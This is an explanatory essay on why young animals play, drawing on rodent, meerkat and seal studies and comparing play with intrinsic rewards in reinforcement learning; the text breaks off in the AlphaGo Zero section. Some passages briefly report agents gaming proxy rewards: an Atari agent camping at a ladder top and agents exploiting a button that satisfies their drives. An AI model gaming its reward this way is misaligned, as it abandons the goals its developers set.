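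In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) tried to find a cleaner method by dividing the cages of young rats with a clear plastic barrier containing 98 small holes. Two rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other through the barrier but couldn't wrestle. The barrier stayed in place for two weeks in one set of experiments and a little over three weeks in another. The pairs then lived together normally until the researchers tested them as adults. The project used 196 rats.

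Males that had lived behind the barrier showed less sexual behavior as adults, were more aggressive toward intruders and spent more time near unfamiliar rats. Females showed none of these changes. Play deprivation did not affect anxiety, memory for objects or recognition of rats they had met before in either sex. In another test, a rat could open a door to free its cagemate from a box with cold water dripping into it. Both males and females did worse at this if they couldn't play, but the researchers tested them while the barrier was still in use, so the test could not show whether the effect lasts.

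This is some of the best evidence that play, at least in male rats, has effects that company alone doesn't. But the barrier also kept the two rats from huddling or getting much exercise by chasing each other. *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels* (2024) suggests that play affects temperament in another rodent.

The rat and meerkat findings don't necessarily conflict. Marquardt and colleagues compared rats that played normally with rats that hardly played, while Sharpe compared meerkats that played a lot with meerkats that played less. If a young animal needs some play to develop normally and further play adds little, we would expect both results. But then the minimum may be small, which wouldn't explain why young animals play as much as they do.

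### What play might be training

Researchers have suggested more than thirty benefits of play. Three of the main ideas describe it as a kind of training but differ on what the animal learns.

The motor training hypothesis holds that play builds the body and the nerves that control it. In an early version, play exercises muscles that animals rarely use but badly need when they fight or flee. Young mammals play most while their muscle fibers are specializing and connections are forming in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. In a later version of the hypothesis, exercise during this period could have permanent effects that the same exercise later would not, which would explain why play is concentrated in youth. The hypothesis doesn't require play to teach any particular skill, so Sharpe's failure to find that play produced better fighters isn't strong evidence against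 it.

According to the self-assessment hypothesis, an animal plays to find out what it can do. A young kangaroo that spars with many partners learns at little risk how strong it is compared with them. Results from pigs give the hypothesis some support. It also predicts that animals will prefer closely matched playmates, because a close match is more informative than an easy win. Meerkats do prefer playmates of similar age, size and ability, but Sharpe found little evidence that self-assessment was the reason.

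Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff put forward a third idea in *Mammalian Play: Training for the Unexpected* (2001). They proposed that animals deliberately put themselves at a disadvantage while playing, by spinning, falling or giving up a strong position, so that they briefly lose control and have to recover it. An animal that has done this many times should regain its footing faster after a slip and stay calmer. The emotional effect fits the hamsters that coped better with defeat. The proposal fits less well with pigs, which play a great deal without seeming to handicap themselves.

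In her thesis, Sharpe thought the most likely function of play was to promote growth of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, citing research in which rats that played more grew heavier brains. By the time of her Scientific American article, she favored an explanation based on stress. Play is exciting and activates some of the same chemical pathways as fear, so young animals may use it to tune their response to danger. She admits that nobody knows whether most other species benefit in the same way as laboratory rats.

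### When an inferior lesson is the better choice

Any theory that play is practice has to explain why an animal doesn't do the real activity instead. Hunting usually teaches hunting better than a game does, and it also provides food. *The practicality of practice*, by Dave Mallpress and Marek Špinka, uses a model to show how an animal could still do best by playing.

The model follows a young mammal through 200 steps, from when it can move around by itself until it is sexually mature. At each step, it chooses whether to use its spare time to forage, play or rest, based on its energy reserves, skill level and age. For the first 50 steps, until weaning, it has a 70 percent chance at each step of getting three units of energy from its parent. It starves if its energy falls to zero, and it needs at least 150 units at the end to breed.

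| Effect of one step | Forage | Play | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of finding 5 units of energy | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of being killed | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Chance of gaining one point of skill | 80% | 50% | 0 |

These are the standard values, and each version of the model changes one or more of them. The young animal learns more from foraging than from play, and foraging is its only source of food apart from its parent. Play uses more energy than foraging and provides none, and its only advantage over foraging is that it is safer.

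Mallpress and Špinka find the best choice by working backward from the last step. Once they know the value of every situation at one step, they can calculate the value of each choice at the step before. For a weaned animal with energy *x* and skill *a* at time *t*, the value of playing is:

(1 − *m*) × [*s* × *V*(*x* − *c*, *a* + 1, *t* + 1) + (1 − *s*) × *V*(*x* − *c*, *a*, *t* + 1)]

Here *m* is the risk of being killed during play, *c* is the energy that play uses and *s* is the chance of gaining a point of skill. *V* is the chance of eventually breeding if the animal makes the best choices from then on. The animal plays whenever playing has a higher value than foraging or resting.

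In the first version of the model, skill helps the animal escape predators. The risk of being killed while foraging starts at 0.5 percent per step and falls to 0.02 percent at the maximum skill of 100. A novice that foraged at all 50 steps before weaning would have about an 18 percent chance of being killed, even with the skill it gained along the way. If it played instead, the chance would be about 1 percent. It would learn less and use up energy, but its parent is feeding it. Animals that start with 100 units of energy therefore spend all their spare time before weaning on play. After weaning they mostly forage, but they still play some until about step 150.

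The second version represents a hunter, such as a wildcat. Skill raises its chance of catching prey from 10 to 90 percent. About 40 percent of the animals play at any time during the first 30 steps, and play disappears by weaning. This much play occurs only when the parent provides food and the young animal starts as a very poor hunter. If its initial success rate is higher than 10 percent, play falls below 5 percent of its lifetime choices.

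In the last two versions, skill improves the animal's chance of mating when it matures. If foraging teaches nothing about mating, the animal plays throughout its youth, even if play teaches very slowly or uses far more energy. Mallpress and Špinka admit that this isn't surprising, since the animal has no other way to learn. In the more interesting version, foraging teaches social skills better than play does, as it might for wolves that hunt together. The animals forage first and begin to play at about step 25, once they have a secure supply of energy and can learn slowly and safely. But if energy beyond the 150 units also improves their breeding success, play becomes very rare.

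In the model, play is therefore beneficial when the real activity is dangerous or unproductive for a beginner, when the lesson will be useful later, and when someone else supplies the food or extra food is worth little. The model shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in any particular species. It uses cats as its example of a hunter, yet Sharpe describes two experiments in which play made no difference to how well cats caught mice. Kittens in one experiment wore goggles that distorted their vision and kept them from playing, and kittens in the other grew up without toys. Studies of coyotes and of grasshopper mice, which hunt insects, also found no link between play and skill at catching prey.

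The mathematics doesn't require the safe activity to be play, either, and it could be a dull drill. Mallpress and Špinka quote the ethologist Caroline Loizos, who saw "no reason why the animal should not just practise." They offer some speculative answers. Prey twists away and the ground is uneven, so the exaggerated movements of play may prepare an animal for real conditions better than perfect repetition would. A varied game can also train several abilities at once, or lead an animal to an action it would not have thought to rehearse. These answers bring the model close to training for the unexpected, though drill would be better for a task that never varies.

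### Fur seals and the danger of play

The model depends on play being much safer than foraging. In the predator version, animals choose play in at least 5 percent of their choices only if foraging starts out at least six times as dangerous as play. Mallpress and Špinka point out that animals can choose safe times and places to play, and that adults often watch over the young. They also acknowledge that animals absorbed in play can miss danger and that contact during play can spread disease.

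The best-known evidence on predation, however, suggests that play is dangerous. In the study of South American fur seals, which Hanson also cites, 22 of the 26 pups that sea lions killed had been playing just before. Sharpe adds that the pups spent 6 percent of their time playing. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an hour of play was about 86 times as dangerous as an hour of anything else: (22 ÷ 0.06) ÷ (4 ÷ 0.94) ≈ 86.

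That ratio almost certainly exaggerates the danger of play itself, because the pups played in water that sea lions could reach and spent much of their remaining time elsewhere. It also comes from a single colony with sea lions hunting nearby, which may be unusual. Still, the seals show that play isn't always the safe alternative, and the model gives no reason to expect play where it is this dangerous.

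For other species, the evidence on danger consists mostly of incidents, which show that play can kill but not how often. Bighorn lambs have impaled themselves on cacti, and young ibex have fallen from cliffs. Sharpe watched two meerkat pups playing on a dune race for the burrow when a lookout spotted an eagle.

### What animals do when food runs short

The energy used in play is easier to measure than the danger. Researchers in the 1980s found that young mammals spend only about 3 to 8 percent of their time playing. Sharpe reports that play takes 2 to 3 percent of the daily energy budget in rats, 4 to 9 percent in cats, 2 percent in pronghorns and 1 percent in white-tailed deer. Even these small amounts add up while an animal is growing. Pronghorn fawns would have been 7 percent larger at weaning if they had put the energy they used in play into growth. That could matter a lot in a species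 like the meerkat, where breeding depends largely on weight.

In the feeding experiment with meerkats, Sharpe and colleagues established that extra food increased play partly through the added energy itself, not only by giving the animals more free time. Pups that had gained more weight over six weeks also played more, while weight gained on a single day did not predict how much a pup played afterward. Play seems to depend more on an animal's longer-term condition than on whether it has just eaten well. Subadults and adults that received food also played more, so the effect isn't limited to growing pups.

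Wild primates show a similar pattern. *The Role of Play in Social Organization* (Baldwin and Baldwin, 1973) reported no play in 261 hours of observing a troop of squirrel monkeys in a Panamanian forest, where food was scarce and the monkeys spent most of the day looking for it. The troop stayed together, though its members interacted less than monkeys in more playful troops. *Environmental influences on play behaviour in immature gelada baboons* (Barrett, Dunbar and Dunbar, 1992) found that young geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, played less when grazing was poor.

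Chimpanzee mothers are an exception. In 2024, Kris Sabbi, Zarin Machanda and colleagues reported on ten years of records from Kibale National Park in Uganda. They found that adult chimpanzees played less with each other when good food was scarce, but mothers kept playing with their young. The mothers may keep playing because their young need it, or they may just be giving in to a persistent infant who has few other playmates when the group splits up to search for food.

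Burghardt's surplus resource theory fits these observations into a general account, in which play appears when an animal has energy and time that it can't put to better use. He names four conditions that favor play: a metabolism that can support vigorous activity, protection from hunger and danger by parents or a safe environment, a need for stimulation and a tendency to get bored without it, and a varied repertoire of behavior. Young mammals fed on milk meet all four. Many reptiles have slower metabolisms and get no parental care, which would explain why they play less. The theory explains when play occurs and is compatible with the idea that play is practice.

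Play may be useful to animals even if they play less when hungry, because an animal close to starvation should postpone a useful activity if its benefits would come too late. The animals in Mallpress and Špinka's model do this. When their reserves are very low, they forage even though play would teach them something useful, because an animal that starves leaves no descendants, however skilled it is. The drop in play when animals are hungry shows that play uses energy and can be put off for a while, but not that animals can do without it forever.

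How the animals fare later is more informative. The squirrel monkeys suggest that a group can function without visible play, but the Baldwins didn't follow a matched group that played through the same shortage. If animals that missed play in a bad year survived and bred as well as others of the same size and condition, that would be strong evidence against a developmental function. The bears provide some support for such a function, since playful cubs survived better and differences in condition and food didn't explain why.

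If play were only a waste, selection could probably have reduced it further. Sharpe mentions that researchers have bred a highly playful strain of house mice, a species that normally hardly plays. Playfulness is therefore partly heritable, at least in mice, and selection can change it. Yet meerkats have kept a tendency to play, which more than doubles when they are well fed. This is compatible with Hanson's observation that play survives near subsistence, since animals can stop playing in a bad season and resume in a good one.

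### Charging a language model for thinking

Developers of language models have a close equivalent of an energy budget. Models that reason through problems in text can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token uses computation. To cut the expense, developers can add a length penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer a reward of zero and a correct answer a reward of:

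1 − *α* × *f*(length)

The function *f* rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer compared with other correct answers to the same question. The developer sets *α*, which is less than 1, to control how much length matters. If *α* is 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. An answer two standard deviations longer earns about 0.82, and one two standard deviations shorter earns about 0.98. Even the longest correct answer earns at least 0.80, so the model never gains by giving a shorter answer that is wrong.

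The models that Arora and Zanette trained wrote much shorter answers and kept most of their accuracy. They shortened their answers proportionally more on easy problems than on hard ones. But in the simulated market of arithmetic agents, a charge for tokens destroyed accuracy because wrong answers earned as much as right ones. Penalizing computation tends to remove any behavior that the rest of the reward doesn't protect, which could include digressions and jokes.

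So far this resembles a hungry meerkat, but the meerkat plays again when food returns. How it behaves depends on its condition, and hunger doesn't change that rule. A length penalty, however, changes the model's parameters. After training, the model keeps giving short answers even if computation becomes plentiful, because its input contains no information about the change. In this respect the penalty is more like selection over generations than like hunger.

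Developers can build a flexible rule. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put a target length in the prompt and trained a model to meet it while still answering correctly, so the same model reasons at length or briefly depending on the target. This is closer to how meerkats adjust, but a longer target makes the model do more work on the problem it was given rather than play.

The two cases also differ in when the benefit arrives. A young bear that plays today may be better at surviving next year, and natural selection acts on both the energy it used and its survival. Arora and Zanette's reward covers one answer at a time. A detour that taught a model something useful for a later problem would lengthen the current answer without raising its reward, so the penalty would discourage the detour however valuable it was. A fairer test of whether a tight budget eliminates play would penalize an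 agent for computation but score it over a long series of related tasks, with a memory that let it apply early lessons to later tasks.

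## The Boxes experiment and the origin of intrinsic rewards

Selection gave animals separate desires for food, sex and play, although a single desire for descendants might seem simpler. An animal with only that desire would have to work out that eating helps it have descendants, and it would play only after concluding that play helps too. The reasons animals evolved separate desires bear on whether an AI agent would need anything similar.

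### Why animals don't simply want descendants

One reason is that an animal has too few descendants to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine an individual with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses those probabilities. The individual tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more, or tosses a coin if they tied. It commits to the worse option a third of the time. An individual that inherits a taste for A, shaped by the experience of many ancestors, chooses correctly every time.

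Another reason is that animals don't understand causes well. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) proves that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to want only descendants. An agent that makes mistakes usually does better if it wants intermediate things such as food.

In their model, an animal gets one opportunity, such as a chance to eat. Its probability of surviving to reproduce is *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. The animal sees imperfect signs of both and forms an estimate, *δ*, of the difference *p* − *q*. Reproducing is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth *y* in itself, so the animal eats whenever *y* + *δ* is greater than zero. Selection favors the value of *y* that satisfies:

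E[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

The left side is the average true advantage of eating when the animal is exactly undecided. If eating were still the better choice in those cases, a slightly stronger taste for it would help, and if it were worse, a slightly weaker taste would. An animal that read the signs correctly would need no taste for eating (*y* = 0) and would eat only for the expected benefit, as people take medicine.

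In one of their examples, the animal knows *p*, its chance of reproducing if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it doesn't eat, *q*, is always one in three, but the animal doesn't know this, and its estimate of *q* is a random number. With no taste for eating, it reproduces 50 percent of the time. A taste worth a third as much as reproducing works best, raising the figure to about 52.5 percent. If the animal knew *q*, it would reproduce 55.6 percent of the time and wouldn't need the taste.

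The taste therefore corrects an error, and its strength doesn't measure how important the activity is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, doesn't need to enjoy courtship. But people can't stop blinking for more than a few seconds, probably because they rarely have good evidence that they should.

Supplying the missing knowledge instead would have been harder for evolution. Selection can easily strengthen a liking for carrots, but building in an understanding of vitamin A would take a huge number of coordinated changes. People seem to have some inborn knowledge of basic grammar, but Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a couple of dozen pages could describe that grammar, while even today's limited science of nutrition would fill thousands. Their model assumes that the animal interprets every sign by the same rule. They admit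 this is unrealistic, but any real animal's rules must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion by treating Nature as an employer who can shape a worker's tastes but can't pass on what it knows. This is a metaphor for selection. The ancestral record contains evidence about what has usually worked, and the individual has evidence about local conditions. In their simplest example, the best utility function is:

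*U* = *y* − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] × (*x* − *s*)²

Here *y* is the number of offspring, *x* is what the individual does and *s* is the best action judging by ancestral experience alone. *λ* is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. If the individual's own information is nine times as precise as ancestral experience, *λ* is 0.1 and the weight on the second term is 1/9. As the individual's information becomes perfect, the second term vanishes and only the number of offspring matters.

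Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many. Hikers hardly ever have a good reason to approach a bear, so an inborn fear serves them well. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and that decision depends more on their own judgment. The example doesn't test the idea.

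In a later version of the same paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) conclude that the strength of an evolved preference depends on how little the individual knows about an outcome's significance. If they are right, intense pleasure in play is weak evidence that play is very valuable. A meerkat pup can't know what wrestling will do for it in two years, so it might need a strong liking for wrestling even if the benefit is modest.

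### A formula for the best reward

Experiments counted against the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, which held that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led them to food. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned liking fades unless the original reward keeps following it, but the appeal of exploring lasts. Children also start to explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that it brings rewards.

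Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from this evidence that evolution built these pleasures in. They then ask which built-in rewards would serve a learning agent best. Engineers usually reward an agent for achieving the designer's goal. Singh and colleagues separate the two, so that the goal is fitness and the reward can be anything that leads the agent to it. They define the optimal reward function as:

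*r*\* = the *r* in *R* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)], where *W* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *W*⟩

An agent *A* has a fixed way of learning. It receives a reward function *r* from a set *R* and lives in a world *W*, drawn at random from a range of possible worlds *P*. Its history *h* is everything that happens to it during its life, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over many worlds and lives.

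The set *R* includes the function that rewards fitness directly, so by definition the optimal reward function can't do worse than that one. The experiments had to show whether it could do better and what else it would reward.

The agent searches for good behavior during its life, while evolution, or a researcher's computer, searches for good reward functions across many lives in an outer search. The outer search can exploit only what the agent's possible environments have in common, and the agent has to learn the rest.

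### Opening empty boxes

The first experiment took place on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Boxes stood in two of the grid's four corners, which gives six possible worlds. The agent could move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box held food. When the agent opened the box, the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step, while the box was still half-open. An open box had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

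The agent learned by a standard method called Q-learning. It kept a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much future reward would follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it updated one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + 0.99 × max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached and *b* is the best action there according to the table. The learning rate *α* controls how fast the estimates change. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

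Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of where the agent was. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life.

| Agent's situation | Best reward, food all its life | Best reward, no food in first half | Best reward for eating alone, no food in first half |
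|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

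In both conditions, the best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. In the condition without early food, a hungry agent lost 0.01 if it had just opened a box and 0.05 otherwise, so opening a box earned no positive reward but reduced the penalty by 0.04.

That was enough to make the agent run between the boxes and open them while they were still empty. By the time food appeared, it had learned where the boxes were and how to reach them, and over its life it ate more than any agent rewarded only for eating. It also learned to go back and forth between the boxes, which produced more food than waiting beside one because a box took ten steps on average to close again, longer than the walk to the other box. Agents with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one box.

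The agents' liking for open boxes had to be moderate. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat. An earlier experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) had a similar result with water. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that did better than rewarding fitness alone penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. If being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent neglected its food.

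Some of the exploration in the Boxes world came from a small penalty for being hungry, which is a simpler source than a liking for boxes. The agent's initial estimates of how good each action was were all close to zero. If every hungry step carries a small penalty, the estimates for actions the agent has tried soon turn negative, and untried actions look better. Even the best reward function based only on eating included this penalty, and agents did much worse without it. A mild penalty can therefore produce some of the same exploration as curiosity.

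Opening an empty box has much in common with play as Burghardt defines it. It does nothing for the agent's present success, it is rewarding in itself, and it comes too early in life to be useful. It fits his fifth criterion badly because the agent is hungry the whole time. But hunger doesn't endanger the agent in the Boxes world, because it can't starve. There are also no predators, and for the first half of its life the agent has nothing better to do. The experiment shows that a reward for play can improve fitness when play does the agent no harm and takes no time from anything more useful. Mallpress and Špinka's model, in which play uses energy and the young can starve, is a better guide to when the benefits of play outweigh its risks.

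The search could also find only rewards that the researchers had made available. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that a reward for playing with them would be possible. The search showed that such a reward helped and how large it should be.

### Four hundred worms

The second experiment produced a much larger effect. The agent lived on a 3-by-3 grid arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only when standing on the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

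This agent learned a model of its world and planned ahead with it, but it had no memory of where it had already looked. Its reward had two parts:

*r* = *β*₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *β*₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

*c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action on the same square in the same condition. The second part is zero if the agent took the action on the previous step, and almost *β*₂ if it hasn't taken it for a long time.

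| Reward | *β*₁ | *β*₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behavior) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck and stopped searching. An agent that acted at random did better because it kept moving. The best reward function gave about 0.89 for an action the agent hadn't taken for ten steps, roughly six times the reward for a worm. As a result, the agent checked the corridors systematically and never stopped.

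Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between rewards for useful things, such as food, and rewards for activities like play. Both increase fitness, and they differ only in how directly they do so.

### Eight steps of foresight

The worm experiment also suggests how curiosity could become unnecessary. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked wouldn't need a reward for trying something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying the agent's abilities. They call an agent "bounded" if it has limits such as short foresight, poor memory or an inaccurate model of the world.

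The researchers first let the agent see the worm from anywhere on the grid and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and for taking actions it had not taken recently.

An agent that didn't plan behaved randomly whatever its reward, so the added reward made no difference. An agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward only for eating. The added reward helped a great deal between these extremes, especially at intermediate planning depths. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

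In the second test, the worm was again invisible from a distance. Over long runs, the agent with the best added reward ate about 745 worms per 10,000 steps. An agent that kept track of where it had looked since its last meal, and planned accordingly, ate about 1,153 with no reward for exploring, so a good memory helped more than curiosity in this test.

The agent with the good memory still explored. It checked the corridors because it expected to find worms there, and it used each empty corridor to decide where to look next. In decision theory, the "value of information" is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision. An agent that can calculate this value will investigate when that is likely to help and stop when it isn't. By Burghardt's first criterion, that kind of search isn't play, because it is fully functional in the context where it occurs.

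Agents with different limits need different rewards, and some of the best rewards discourage exploration. In another test, two squares in the middle of the grid were dark and the agent couldn't tell them apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept wandering into the dark squares and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward function penalized places where the agent's predictions kept failing, so the agent learned to avoid those places rather than explore them. It took a longer route around the dark squares and ate 0.090 worms per step, close to the best possible for an agent that avoids the dark.

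Sorg and colleagues conjecture that intrinsic rewards become less useful as agents become less bounded. Taken alone, this suggests that a very capable AI agent would have little use for a built-in love of exploring. Language models are already free of one limit that Samuelson and Swinkels describe, since they can read the thousands of pages on nutrition that evolution couldn't put into an animal's brain.

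But Sorg and colleagues stress that practical agents are bounded, and whether an agent is bounded depends on its world as well as its abilities. Eight steps were enough because the grid had nine squares. With five actions, there are about 390,000 possible eight-step sequences and about 95 trillion twenty-step sequences. Good planning methods avoid checking every sequence, but an agent that does scientific research or competes with other agents faces far more possibilities than any computer could work through. Payoffs may also change during its life. Engineers still give some agents an exploration bonus, an extra reward for finding things new to the agent.

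The results therefore support the prediction that agents should need less built-in curiosity for any given task as they improve, but not that curiosity will disappear. If their tasks get harder at the same pace, they may need as much as before. Sorg and colleagues found the largest benefit at middling ability, so a weak agent might gain more from curiosity as it improved. All this evidence comes from small artificial worlds, where researchers could calculate or closely approximate the best possible behavior.

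### Evolved and machine-made rewards

Singh and colleagues crudely imitated evolution by choosing the best rewards from a list. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let rewards evolve through births and deaths. Their simulated agents searched for food on a flat surface, used energy by living and moving, and were more likely to die when energy ran low. Well-fed agents had more offspring, which inherited their parent's reward function with small random changes. Each agent learned from its own rewards during its life.

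A positive reward for food evolved reliably. Kanagawa and Doya expected a negative reward for movement, like fatigue, because moving uses energy. In some populations a slightly negative one evolved, but in others the reward for movement was strongly positive. This surprised them because rewarding movement can make agents overactive and inefficient at finding food. The positive reward may have survived because it did too little harm for selection to remove it, or because active agents came across more food. The reward for movement was smaller when food was scarcer, which fits the general idea that scarcity works against habits that use extra energy.

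Another approach, proposed in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), is to skip the intermediate tastes and reward agents directly for the survival and copying of their genes. In one version, an agent earns a point for each living relative, multiplied by the share of genes they have in common. This comes close to making agents want descendants. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, this approach should work best for agents that understand their world well, and poorly for beginners.

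Rewards for intermediate steps have the opposite weakness, because an agent may never move on to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that had to climb a ladder to reach a key in an Atari game. The agent was rewarded for being near success and could collect that reward repeatedly at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the intrinsic rewards researchers have designed so far tend to fail in characteristic ways, although some might make up for one another's faults.

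*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested the strengths and weaknesses of rewards found by computer search. Its agents solved grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each agent had four simple drives: to see new views, pick things up, put things down, and operate doors or boxes. The search adjusted the strength of each drive and how quickly it returned after being satisfied. The resulting reward function rewarded the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each attempt, while the drive to see new views slowly built up again.

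Agents with these drives solved a puzzle not used in the search 46 percent of the time, averaged over training. The rate was 6 percent for agents with a standard novelty bonus and less than 1 percent for agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle. General drives can therefore help with a task they weren't selected for. But specific knowledge helped more, since agents with a hand-designed reward that picked out the right key and door reached 77 percent.

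Metoyer then retrained agents with the same drives on one of the original puzzles and added a button that satisfied all the drives at once. Average success fell from 83 percent to 14 percent, lower than the 29 percent for agents with no drives. Late in training, button presses made up only about 8 percent of the agents' actions, less than the 14 percent that random choice would produce. But those presses gave the agents nearly all the reward that their drives could provide, and most never learned to solve the puzzle. The search had offered no protection against this because the button didn't exist while it was running. Human tastes similarly evolved before contraception, so selection hadn't adapted them to it.

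Language models can now write reward functions. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a project at Google DeepMind, one language model reviews a population of reward programs and suggests changes, and another writes the new code. The system trains an agent on each program. A program survives only if its own agent is the best in the population at earning its reward and does better than random behavior, but the program doesn't have to serve any outside purpose.

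One of the test worlds was a card table with a deck, a hand and nine possible actions, but no rules for winning. Before evolving any programs there, the researchers chose ten goals, which they did not use in the evolution. On these goals, a controller that could only switch between 15 of the evolved agents generally did better after 10,000 rounds of practice than a new agent trained on the goal for 20,000. Behavior learned for no particular purpose proved useful later, as many theories of play propose. However, the comparison doesn't count the 15 agents' earlier practice. Such an aimless period is worthwhile only if the agent later meets enough new goals to make up for the extra practice, and a developer who needs an agent for a single fixed job would do better to train it on that job.

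### Reward without pleasure

We can't conclude that the agent in the Boxes world enjoyed opening its boxes. Singh and colleagues warn against confusing two senses of "reward". In psychology, a reward is an object or event that makes an animal come back for more. In reinforcement learning, it is a number that guides learning, which corresponds more closely to a signal from neurons in the brain. The learning method works the same way wherever the number comes from and whatever it stands for.

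The rewards in the Boxes experiment reveal little about feeling. If negative rewards meant suffering, a programmer could end the suffering by adding a constant to the reward function. In the condition without early food, the agent received a negative reward at every step for half its life. Adding 0.05 to every entry in its reward function would remove all the negative rewards without changing which behavior was best, though it would change how the agent explored at first, because its initial estimates would no longer be optimistic.

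Neuroscientists also divide animal reward into liking, wanting and learning. Kanagawa and Doya compare liking to the reward function, wanting to the learned policy, and learning to the process by which an agent comes to estimate the value of each state. The paired parts do similar jobs, but this is not evidence that a simulated agent likes anything.

Robson and Robalino distinguish related senses of "utility" in people. Economists can use the word to describe someone's choices, or to name the brain activity that drives those choices. They treat a third sense, felt pleasure, as more tentative. The reward in these experiments resembles the second sense because it is a quantity inside the machine that shapes what the agent does. The experiments provide no evidence about whether the agent feels pleasure. An AI agent could therefore have a strong built-in drive to explore and feel nothing, so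 Bostrom's worry about the loss of enjoyment would remain even if the drive survived.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has stressed that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness, which is why a well-fed cat still stalks birds. Singh and colleagues agree that even sex, though closely tied to reproduction, is only a predictor of evolutionary success, like childhood play.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove what selection would favor in an agent that understood everything. Given Yudkowsky's point, it doesn't follow that an agent with other tastes would give up those tastes once it understood where they came from. People who learn why sugar tastes good still like it. An AI agent that acquired a drive to explore during training could likewise keep that drive after it stopped being useful, until someone retrained the agent or a rival without the drive replaced it.

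## AlphaZero and practice without play

Play may give a young animal safe practice, well-matched opponents and a variety of situations. Engineers can supply all of these to an AI agent without giving it a liking for play. One method is self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. According to *SPADE* (2026), self-play has been central to AI since the 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro used it to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program.

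### Learning Go from random moves

In 2016, the program AlphaGo, made by the AI company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how one neural network learned the game by repeating four steps:

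1. The network takes a position and gives a probability *p* for each possible move, along with an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search explores 1,600 continuations. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far and that it has tried less often. The share of the search that goes to each move becomes an improved probability, π.
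3. The program picks a move according to π and then does the same for the other side, until the game ends with a result *z* of +1 or −1.
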